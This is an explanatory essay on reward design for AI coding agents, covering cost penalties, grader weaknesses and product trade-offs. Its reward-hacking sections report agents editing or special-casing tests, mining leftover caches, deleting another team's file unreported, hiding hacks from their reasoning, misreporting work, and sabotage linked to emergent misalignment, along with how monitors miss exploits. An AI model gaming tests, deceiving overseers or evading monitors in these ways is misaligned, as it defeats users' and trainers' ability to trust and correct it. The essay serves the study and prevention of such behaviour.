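No single λ suits every user, so SWE-2 has several effort levels, including medium, high and max, each with its own λ. Cognition sets each λ from the performance of the base model, Kimi K3, before training. Imagine a graph with average cost along the bottom and success rate up the side. The best results available at each cost form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, which is steep at first and then flattens out as extra spending helps less. Each level's λ is the slope of the curve at that level's point. With invented numbers:

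| Effort level | Average cost | Success rate | Gain from a little more spending | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $1 | 40% | 6 points per dollar | 0.06 |
| High | $3 | 48% | 3 points per dollar | 0.03 |
| Max | $8 | 55% | 1 point per dollar | 0.01 |

Suppose running a large test suite costs $0.50 and raises the chance of success by 1.2 percentage points. To be worth the cost, it would have to add 3 points at medium effort, 1.5 at high effort, or 0.5 at max effort. So training would encourage the agent to run the suite only at max effort.

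Setting λ equal to the slope is sensible because small moves along the curve then don't raise the reward. The model can raise it only by solving more tasks at the same cost or by lowering the cost at the same success rate. If λ at max effort were instead 0.03, the model could raise its reward by reducing cost until it behaved like the high level. If λ at medium effort were 0.03, the model could raise its reward by increasing cost, and the medium and high levels would merge. Cognition describes the aim as advancing the whole curve while preserving its shape. It trained all the levels in one run, whereas Kimi K3's developers had trained a separate expert for each combination of subject and effort level and then merged them.

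Cursor and Cognition are penalizing somewhat different things. Cognition wants training to reflect what users pay, so every dollar counts equally. Cursor's curve more closely models a user's patience. Someone waiting for an agent to fix a typo would probably prefer Cursor's rule, and a company paying for thousands of overnight runs would prefer Cognition's.

### Cheap failures and missing quality

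SWE-2's rule subtracts cost from the rewards of failed attempts too. Suppose four attempts at a task fail after spending $1, $2, $3 and $6, with λ at 0.03. Their rewards are −0.03, −0.06, −0.09 and −0.18, so the $1 attempt gets an advantage of +0.06 and the $6 attempt gets −0.09. Stopping early was right if the task was hopeless, but if a longer attempt might have solved it, training has made that attempt less likely. The effect is small here, but dividing by the standard deviation would turn these advantages into +1.07 and −1.60, as large as those from real successes and failures.

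A gated cost penalty, as in the search agent's reward, avoids this by applying only to successful attempts. But an agent can then use any amount of resources on a hopeless task without penalty. Which problem is worse depends on how often the agent's failures are near misses.

A cost penalty can also work against quality. Patch E fixes the date bug by writing out the length of each month, while Patch A uses the library's helper function. Both pass the tests, but suppose finding the helper takes two extra searches that cost $0.10 in total. With λ at 0.06, Patch A earns 0.006 less than Patch E, even though its code is better. The difference is tiny, but it consistently favors the worse patch. The penalty also discourages reading the style guide or writing a more thorough test. A tests-only reward gives no credit for quality that the tests can't detect, and adding a cost penalty makes the agent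 lose reward for the extra work that quality takes.

The obvious remedy is to add a quality score that raises the reward for better code by more than the extra effort lowers it. Here, Patch A would have to score at least 0.006 higher than Patch E, which is easy to achieve if the judge detects the helper at all.

### What happened in Cognition's models

Cognition added a length penalty for the final version of SWE-1.6. In *Introducing SWE 1.6*, Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report that this version looped far less than the preview and ran tools in parallel more often, while scoring about the same on SWE-Bench Pro. When they compared training runs, the share of tasks solved was similar with the penalty, and the number of turns stayed flat. Much of the preview's extra work was evidently unnecessary. They call the penalty one contributing factor, though, so other changes may also have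 contributed to the improvement.

A model trained to be concise can still take a long time on a task. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes an "alternating length penalty" meant to make output concise without sacrificing correctness, and lists concise reasoning among the habits the model acquired. But the model explored codebases at length before editing anything, and users complained that it did this even for simple tasks.

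SWE-2 cut those runs dramatically. These are Cognition's averages for the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1's main set:

| Model | Steps per run |
|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 |
| SWE-2, medium effort | 53 |
| SWE-2, high effort | 80 |
| SWE-2, max effort | 98 |

SWE-1.7 typically took 48 steps before it started editing, while SWE-2 at medium effort took 18. At that level, SWE-2 also scored higher and cost 81% less per task. The cost penalty probably helped, but SWE-2 also started from a much larger base model and trained in three times as many environments. Cognition attributes the largest savings to the model being better at identifying which parts of a codebase matter. The differences between SWE-2's three effort levels are better evidence that the penalty works, since all three come from the same model and training run.

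Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that rollout length tended to swing up and down during earlier training, which often destabilized it. Controlling these swings let Cognition train on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2, though SWE-2.1 also had a broader set of training tasks.

### SWE-check and when to start charging

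The clearest warning about cost penalties comes from SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in code changes instead of writing them. Cognition built it with Applied Compute, a company that trains specialized models. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team's coworkers tried existing models and found the ones good enough for the job too slow to use while editing code.

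The basic reward combines precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports:

R = ½ × precision + recall

This rule also has a gate, which sets the score to 0 if any reported bug combines two separate issues. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of two parts, which is fairly safe here because both measure whether the model found the right bugs.

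Oddly, Feng and colleagues wanted to emphasize precision, since an early version had reported too many harmless changes as bugs, yet recall has twice the weight. The explanation lies in how they chose the weights. Their real target was an F-score, a standard way of combining average precision and average recall:

F = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The average of the F-scores for individual rollouts isn't the same as the F-score of their average precision and recall, so the target couldn't serve directly as a reward for each rollout. Feng and colleagues calculated how much F would rise for a small increase in precision or recall from the model's starting performance, and used the two slopes as weights. By the formula, recall gets twice the weight of precision if precision starts out about 2.8 times as high as recall. From that starting point, raising recall by finding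 more bugs improves F faster than raising precision by the same amount, even though F itself favors precision. The weights in a sum can therefore depend as much on the model's current weaknesses as on what the trainer values. They may also need to change as the model improves, although Feng and colleagues found that theirs stayed accurate enough to keep fixed.

They set the speed penalty using data on how long people waited before switching away from SWE-check. The penalty for a given delay is based on the share of users who would have left by then, and it runs from 0 for an instant answer to 1 for the longest delays. If 30% of users leave within ten seconds, a ten-second answer gets a penalty of about 0.3. A straight line or Cursor's curve might not match this pattern, because users may hardly mind the first few seconds and then leave in large numbers.

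When Feng and colleagues trained a model for accuracy and speed together from the start, it tended to settle for very fast but shallow analysis that missed real bugs. They got a better model by training for accuracy alone in a long first phase, then adding a penalty for delay in a much shorter second one. The model first became faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains in speed reduced accuracy noticeably more, so they chose a stopping point that suited how people used the product. The final model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out tasks like those in training and ran about ten times as fast. On bugs from Cognition's own codebase, its F-score was still 0.29 lower than Opus's.

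SWE-2's inequality suggests why the early penalty did harm. An untrained model can't yet use extra time well, so a longer analysis barely raises its chance of finding a bug, while the penalty for delay is certain. Training therefore favors short analyses, and as the model produces fewer long ones, it has little chance to learn when they help.

SWE-2 succeeded with cost in its reward formula and no separate phase for capability, but its base model, Kimi K3, had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on coding tasks. SWE-2 therefore in effect began where SWE-check's second phase did. Its cost penalties were also based on what extra effort already achieved in the base model. This suggests that a trainer should measure what extra effort achieves before penalizing it, though nobody has published a test of early and late penalties on an agent that writes code.

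### What the companies don't disclose about quality

SWE-2's published formula has no separate term for quality. Since S can only be 0 or 1, any standard for scope, style or design has to be part of what counts as success. If S means only that the tests passed, the formula would give Patch E a higher reward than Patch A. If S also includes blockers like FrontierCode's, Patch B might fail, but the agent would still get no extra reward for a fix that is better than acceptable.

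The accounts of Cognition's other models don't settle the question. Pan and colleagues say that the principles behind FrontierCode informed the training of SWE-1.7, but they give no weights for quality. The announcements of SWE-1.6 and SWE-2.1 contain no reward formula. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model with an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. It mentions only "some tweaks" to SWE-2's reinforcement learning method and credits most of the improvement to better and more varied tasks, whose instructions and graders Cognition had audited. SWE-2's training raised Kimi K3's score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0%, but that score depends mostly on clearing blockers, so the gain is weak evidence that training rewarded quality beyond clearing them.

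Cursor discloses more about what it rewards but less about how it combines the rewards. It says that Composer 2's reward depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. It also lists extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. It doesn't give the weights of these extra rewards and penalties or say whether a patch must be correct to earn the rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether good style could make up for a wrong fix.

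Masud and colleagues propose that developers report which part of the reward represents the real task, how they put the parts on a common scale, and how much the results change with the weights. They also recommend training without each part in turn to see what it contributes. A company may not want to publish all of that, since its reward is part of what it sells, but it could reveal a good deal by publishing the rewards its system gives to a few patches like A, B, C and D.

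## How agents earn the reward without making a good change

A coding agent can earn a high reward by doing the task well or by exploiting a weakness in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, define reward hacking as using a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability the task is supposed to measure. They reserve "cheating" for people who tamper with the benchmark, as when a company stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Most researchers use the word for agents too.

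### Telling a hack from a mistake

The reward alone can't identify a hack. Suppose three patches pass the date bug's weak hidden test, which checks only the two dates in the issue. The first still accepts 31 April because the agent made an honest error and thought the bug affected only February. The second fixes the whole bug in a valid way that nobody foresaw, using a calendar function that the library's maintainers had forgotten about. The third, Patch C, is a hack that recognizes only the two dates in the test.

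Patch C is a hack if the agent understood that the user wanted impossible dates rejected. If the user had written "make these two strings give an error and change nothing else", Patch C would be a faithful answer to a badly worded request. A reasonable test is whether the agent could expect the user to be satisfied after seeing how the patch works. The answer depends on what the agent understood, which the patch rarely shows.

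Researchers can test an agent's motives by changing what it believes about the grader. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, but finishing the task required editing it. According to 钛媒体's Chinese-language account of the study, *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern.

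### Cursor's feature-deletion tasks

While training Composer 2.5, Cursor needed harder tasks because the agent had begun to solve most of its training problems. One of its methods for creating them is feature deletion. An agent removes the code for a tested feature from a codebase with a large set of tests, leaving everything else working. The training task is to write the feature again, and the tests provide the reward. The method needs no issue or pull request, and the deleted code shows that a solution exists.

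But traces of the deleted code can survive and reveal the answer. In one task, the agent recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes) from a cache left behind by a Python tool. In another, the agent decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered both cases with AI agents that monitor its training.

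Training can strongly reinforce a trick like this even if it's rare at first, and the effect is larger on tasks that are harder to do honestly. If one of eight attempts at a hard task finds a leftover file and passes while the other seven fail, its advantage is 1 − 1/8, or +0.875. On an easy task where seven of eight attempts pass, each success gets only +0.125.

It's less clear that the agent did anything wrong. A developer who had lost a file would be grateful to a colleague who recovered the signature from a cache. And if the hidden tests call the function by a name that the task description doesn't give, the agent has only recovered something a fair description would have included. But Cursor wanted the agent to practice building a feature, and the more old code the agent recovers, the less it has to build. A signature gives away fairly little compared with a complete copy of the deleted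 function, which would leave nothing to build.

The trainer therefore has to decide separately whether the agent broke a rule and whether the attempt deserves a reward. An attempt that copies the deleted code shouldn't earn anything, since rewarding it teaches the agent to search for leftovers. But a heavy penalty could discourage resourcefulness that users want. Cognition mentions that when SWE-2 couldn't use the integration it needed, it reconstructed the data from the history of a Slack channel. The agent already had access to that channel, but it would have broken a rule if it had found a way into one that was closed to it.

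Most developers would look for a published fix before writing their own, but on Terminal-Bench an agent that finds the solution online gets a reward of 0, because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can solve the problem on its own.

Other cases involve harm to someone outside the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. If the agent never checked who was using the file, this looks more like carelessness than an exploit. But it fits Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking, which covers crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scorer.

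### Four parts of a grader that can fail

An agent can earn the reward without making a good change when a patch can pass the tests without the behavior they are supposed to check. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), for example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a check in a test file despite an instruction not to modify the tests. An agent can also earn the reward by using an answer that the environment contains or gives access to, as when Terminal-Bench agents found solutions on the internet.

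An agent can raise a quality metric without improving the code. For example, Zhong and colleagues cite a METR report that o3 tampered with the clock timing its program. If a judge grades the change, the agent may be able to persuade it with a bad justification. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its task, it explained this as "backward compatibility", and the model monitoring it accepted the excuse.

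These weaknesses need different fixes. Stricter tests don't help if the answer is still on the disk, and removing it still leaves the problem of a judge that accepts the agent's claims without checking them. Products that also train on live user feedback have another weakness, since agents can learn to please users without doing better work.

### Tasks that can't be passed honestly

It's hard to measure how often agents cheat, because someone has to inspect each suspicious success. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by having Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in SWE-bench Verified tasks to contradict the task description, so that an honest solution should fail. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong. For the date bug, a test might require `parse_date` to accept 30 February 2025. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other, for example by requiring the function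 to both accept and reject that date. The researchers kept a task only if the original code and the reference patch both failed the altered tests, which left 349 tasks in each version.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

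GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. An agent that passed a one-off task might have treated the test as a correction to the description, although its instructions ruled this out. That explanation is much less plausible for the conflicting tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5, o3 and other OpenAI models used a variety of methods, including code that detected the test and handled it differently. Claude models mostly edited the tests.

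The agents cheated more often on tasks that were easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the codebase, so a complicated task can make cheating harder too. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, probably because they turned to shortcuts after honest attempts failed.

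Newer models seem to cheat less, though the tests differ. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of Anthropic's set of impossible coding problems, and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a cheating rate of 8.0% in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

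A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. In an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the experiment very tentative, and it covers a single task. But if the effect is general, benchmark results will understate how often a model cheats in real use.

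### Whether cheating on code spreads

An agent that learns to fool tests could become bad at coding and, more worryingly, might also learn something more general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones it could exploit.

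The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same time, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, although training had never directly rewarded this behavior. It cooperated with malicious users, and in about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on a codebase for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

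Three measures reduced the spread. The first was to stop the model from cheating in training. The second was to make safety training more varied, since the usual chat-based training made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

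The success of inoculation prompting suggests that when a model cheats despite knowing it shouldn't, training reinforces both the trick and a general willingness to break rules. If the instructions permit the trick, using it isn't disobedient, so training reinforces that willingness less.

The size of the effect varies a lot between setups. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the study with openly available models and tasks. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but serious misconduct appeared only in some of the tests. It remains unclear under what conditions cheating on code leads to other misconduct.

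Claude models have also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Faulty rewards could plausibly encourage both habits, though the incidents alone don't show that they did.

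### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it often mentions a shortcut they are about to take. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, compares the model's behavior at the beginning and end of the run:

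| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had become rarer. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, the model took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The number it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned would have about quadrupled.

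In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's earlier silence about them. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Any grader that reads an agent's explanations can have the same effect. Imagine a judge that believes what agents write about their patches, and four attempts at the date bug:

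| Patch | The agent's explanation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | "Rejects all impossible dates" | 1 | +0.25 |
| Patch D | "Rejects all impossible dates" | 1 | +0.25 |
| Patch C | "Handles only the two dates in the issue" | 0 | −0.75 |
| Patch C | "Rejects all impossible dates" | 1 | +0.25 |

The last two patches are identical, but training discourages the true explanation and reinforces the false one as strongly as a real fix. A judge given only the patches might miss the flaw in both, but it wouldn't train the agent to lie about the flaw.

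Agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed that its solution used numbers that didn't match its code. The claims were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms.

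A judge should therefore treat an explanation as a claim to check against the patch and the recorded commands. An agent that admits a flaw should never score lower than if it had submitted the same patch without comment. A trainer could even reward the admission slightly, as long as the flawed patch still scores well below a real fix.

### Better tests and cleaner environments

Hiding the tests is the simplest defense against agents that edit or special-case them. In ImpossibleBench, it reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks without the tests to guide them. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the ordinary success rate. Read-only access was less effective against special-casing, so it mainly helped with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests.

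A trainer can give the agent some tests to work with and grade it on others that use different inputs, which would catch Patch C. But hidden tests don't stop the agent from finding answers elsewhere in the environment.

A trainer can clean the environment by building each task from a fresh copy of the code, deleting caches and compiled files, and cutting off the internet. These steps are easy once someone knows what to look for, but the program needs some of the files that leak information. A Java project, for example, usually needs the compiled code of its outside libraries to run, and an agent can decompile that code. Cutting off the internet also removes the documentation that a developer would normally read.

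Trainers can use the agent to find weaknesses in their graders and fix them during training. Cognition repeatedly used earlier checkpoints, or saved versions, of SWE-2 to make its graders harder to exploit. An agent that has trained against a grader has already discovered some of its faults. A trainer could have a checkpoint attempt every task, inspect the suspicious successes, repair the graders and resume training. People who write rubrics already try to trick their own rubrics before training starts, but a checkpoint can make thousands of attempts. However, a checkpoint finds only the exploits within its own ability, while the agent in training keeps getting better.

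### Monitors and what they miss

Trainers can also have a model read the rollouts and flag suspicious ones. Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every successful attempt and has an AI judge check it. How much cheating a monitor catches depends heavily on how complicated the code is. On short programming puzzles, the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

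Monitors catch reward hacking better when they can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model, and it was far more effective when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. Google's incident shows how easily a trainer can lose this advantage by penalizing what the monitor finds in the reasoning.

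Even when a monitor is used to penalize cheating, an agent can still earn more by cheating than by working honestly. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly in 30% of attempts or cheat successfully every time, and the monitor catches 60% of the cheating, which then gets a reward of 0. Cheating earns 0.4 on average, while honest work earns 0.3. The trainer could make honest work earn more by catching more than 70% of the cheating, or by lowering the reward for caught cheating below about -0.17. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt.

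The larger problem is that a monitor catches some exploits more often than others. Suppose it detects one exploit 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the agent starts by using both equally, the monitor catches half of all cheating. But if an undetected exploit earns a reward of 1 and a detected one earns 0, the first exploit earns 0.1 on average and the second earns 0.9, so training makes the second more common. Eventually the monitor catches only about 10% of cheating, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Baum (2026) uses this kind of analysis in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* to argue that further training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive.

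*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. When the monitor flags an attempt, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the trainers remove afterward. Removing them also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, presumably because those hacks relied on some of the same learned behavior as the ones it had caught. So far the researchers have tried this only on small models with simple monitors.

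Comparing attempts can also make a judge harder to fool. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. Comparing two patches might help in the same way, unless both use the same trick.

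### Saying what is wanted

Clear instructions are cheap, and they sometimes make a remarkable difference. These are cheating rates on ImpossibleBench's conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | 92% → 1% | o3: over 85% → 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | o3: 49% → 12% |

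The strict instructions told agents to stop if they found a faulty test. On the realistic tasks, this had little effect until agents also had an explicit way to stop, and even that helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. An instruction not to hack reduced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on Anthropic's impossible problems from 37.5% to 20%. Instructions may work less well against tricks that their author didn't think of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a way to test this by planting exploits that a program can detect and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

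In training, an instruction can do harm if the grader doesn't enforce it. If the prompt forbids changing the tests but a patch that changes them still earns 1, training rewards the agent for disobeying. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that this is the worst combination, since misconduct spread less when the prompt allowed what the grader rewarded. Trainers should check that the grader enforces a prohibition before adding it to the prompt. If they can't, inoculation prompting may be safer, though the agent will still learn to exploit the grader.

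Agents also need to be rewarded for stopping when a task is faulty. If an agent that reports a faulty task gets 0, training treats the report like any other failure, and the agent will gradually stop making reports. Partial credit would fix this, but the agent could then earn it by reporting every hard task as faulty. A trainer could mix in tasks already known to be sound or faulty, and give credit only for reports on the faulty ones.

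## Product choices that decide what gets rewarded

Even a grader that no agent could fool would have to favor some behaviors over others. Two companies could train agents on the same tasks, with equally sound tests, and still disagree about whether an agent should ask a question first, fix a similar bug nearby or explain its work at length. The right choice often depends on the product, because a developer who watches an agent work needs different things from one who leaves it running overnight.

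### One bug in three products

Suppose a developer has `parse_date` open in an editor, selects it and types "reject impossible dates". The developer is waiting, will see the patch in seconds and can correct it almost as quickly. Another developer asks an agent to fix all of the library's date handling overnight and will read the result in the morning. In a third product, an agent monitors the library's issues and opens pull requests by itself, so its reader is a maintainer who never asked for the work. Sensible behavior might look like this:

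| | Quick edit | Overnight task | Automatic pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Few, since the user can correct a wrong guess | Before starting, then almost none | Only if no reasonable default exists |
| Exploration | The function and its immediate surroundings | As much as the task needs | Enough to learn the conventions and find duplicate work |
| Testing | A fast check | The full test suite, repeatedly | The full test suite and a new test |
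| Explanation | One sentence | Decisions made and problems left | Enough for a stranger to review the change |

A patch that is ideal for one product can be a poor result for another. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer at Cognition who often edited configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Existing agents made the edits correctly but took about 20 seconds, while SWE-1.5 took under 5. Tests would give both edits the same grade. The engineer cared about the delay because 20 seconds is long enough to lose concentration, but nobody would notice it in an overnight run.

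### Ask or proceed

If an answer would remove all doubt, a question is worth asking when:

chance of a wrong guess × time lost to a wrong guess > time lost to the question

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether `parse_date` should return `None` or raise an error, and its best guess is wrong 30% of the time. In a quick edit, a wrong guess wastes about a minute, so guessing wastes 18 seconds on average. If the user needs 20 seconds to read and answer a question, the agent should proceed without asking. Before an eight-hour overnight run, asking the same question saves 2.4 hours on average. But if the doubt arises at 2 a.m. with six hours of work left, stopping to ask wastes all six hours, while guessing wastes 1.8 hours on average. The agent should then make a choice that is easy to reverse and tell the user about it in the morning.

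Whether an agent should ask or guess depends on more than time. Users delegate work partly to avoid making small decisions, and the codebase often contains the answer. But when a wrong guess would be hard to undo, such as one about which customer records to delete, even a small chance of error justifies asking.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about a Cursor engineer who evaluates models, describes two tasks from Cursor's internal benchmark that test this judgment. One is a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed) followed by the word "fix". Asking what to fix would only annoy the user. In the other, the user blames the wrong module. A good agent would investigate before doing what the user says, then explain where the fault is.

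Training with tests alone discourages agents from asking questions, whatever the product. If nobody in the training environment can answer, an agent that stops to ask submits no patch and gets a reward of 0. A trainer who wants the agent to ask needs a person or a model to play the user.

### The minimal fix or the thorough one

A developer working in an editor can ask for a fix to `parse_time` in a second message, which takes seconds, but would have to find and undo an unwanted edit, so the minimal fix is better for this user. An overnight agent should usually fix both of two identical bugs, because a user who wakes up to find one still there may have to wait another night. An automatic pull request should probably fix one bug and mention the other, since a maintainer may want only one of the changes.

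Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 has criteria for thoroughness, while Cursor has a separate test for needless editing, made up of questions the agent should answer without changing the code. A developer who asks "Why does `parse_date` accept 30 February?" may want a fix next, or may be writing a bug report and need the code left as it is.

If one model serves all these products, the agent needs some way to tell them apart. Suppose a thorough fix earns a reward of 1 in overnight tasks and 0.6 in quick edits, while a minimal fix earns 0.6 in overnight tasks and 1 in quick edits. If half the training tasks are of each kind and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, both fixes earn 0.8 on average, so training favors neither. If the vendor's standing instructions identify the product, the agent can learn to choose the fix that earns 1 in each.

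### Whose conventions apply

An agent can get conventions from the user's request, an instruction file in the repository, and the habits its vendor trained into it. Many projects keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, with rules for testing and style. FrontierCode (Lu et al.) gives agents guidelines of this kind.

When a request conflicts with the file, the agent has reason to follow the user, who knows what the change is for and may be making a justified exception. But the file records what the team agreed, which the user may have forgotten or never read. In a private experiment, the agent should follow the user. If other people will have to maintain the change, the agent could follow the file as far as the request allows and point out any remaining conflict. An agent that opens pull requests in someone else's project has little excuse for ignoring the project's rules.

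Vendor defaults matter most when neither the user nor the file settles the question. A consistent default makes an agent predictable, but it also applies one company's taste to every codebase whose owners haven't written down their own. A default can also arise without anyone choosing it. Teo and colleagues found that rewarding only test results leads to wordy code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. In the date library, such a block could hide the error the user asked for. Teo's team therefore added written quality criteria and an agent that tries out finished features in a web browser.

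Trainers can test whether an agent gives priority to the right instructions. Cursor separately evaluates how well its model follows the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the project's rules. It also removes some tools from certain training environments so that the model doesn't rely too much on one way of working and is easier to direct.

### What to disclose and how much to leave for review

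After a quick edit, the user can see the changed lines, so a long message just repeats them. After an overnight run, the final message should include what the patch doesn't show, such as a guess the agent made about `None`, a test it couldn't run or a setting it changed outside the repository. Leaving these out saves the user a minute of reading but may lead to hours of extra work later.

Several rewards discourage agents from disclosing the limits of their work. Cursor's length penalty counts the words of the final message along with the rest of the agent's effort, so every caveat slightly lowers the reward. User feedback can have the same effect, because a user who reads "I didn't test leap years" may complain or ask for more work, while a user who isn't told may approve. Anthropic also observed that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently, even when people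 find it mediocre. Using a separate agent as the judge helped, although that agent could also be too lenient. A trainer who rewards true and important disclosures should make that reward larger than the penalty for the extra words.

The amount of checking left to the user matters more as people run several agents at once. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the emerging bottleneck. An agent can reduce this work by running more tests, splitting a large change into readable parts or showing the output that proves the bug is gone. But a user who reads nothing won't understand the code when it fails. It is reasonable for the agent to run the checks that a machine can repeat and for the user to make the decisions that depend on the product's purpose.

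Some interruptions come from the agent's choice of tools. The preview of Cognition's SWE-1.6 tended to use terminal commands rather than the tools built into Windsurf, Cognition's code editor. Choudhury and colleagues explain that users sometimes have to approve terminal commands by hand, so this kept interrupting the work. Removing the approvals would have made the agent faster but riskier, since a terminal command can delete files. Instead, Cognition trained the final version to use the built-in tools more often.

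### Composer 2's rewards for behavior

Several of these choices led to Composer 2's extra rewards for style and communication and its penalties for poor tool use. For example, if the agent leaves items open on its to-do list, the patch is no worse, but the user can't tell whether the agent forgot the work or finished it without updating the list.

The same is true of the two habits that prompted Cursor to add rewards during training: reasoning at length in code comments and doing everything through the terminal. Neither habit necessarily makes a test fail. But the comments would clutter the user's files, and a product can't display and undo an edit as neatly when it's made inside a terminal command. Cursor doesn't explain why the comments appeared, but its length penalty may have penalized the model less for reasoning in comments than in its usual thinking.

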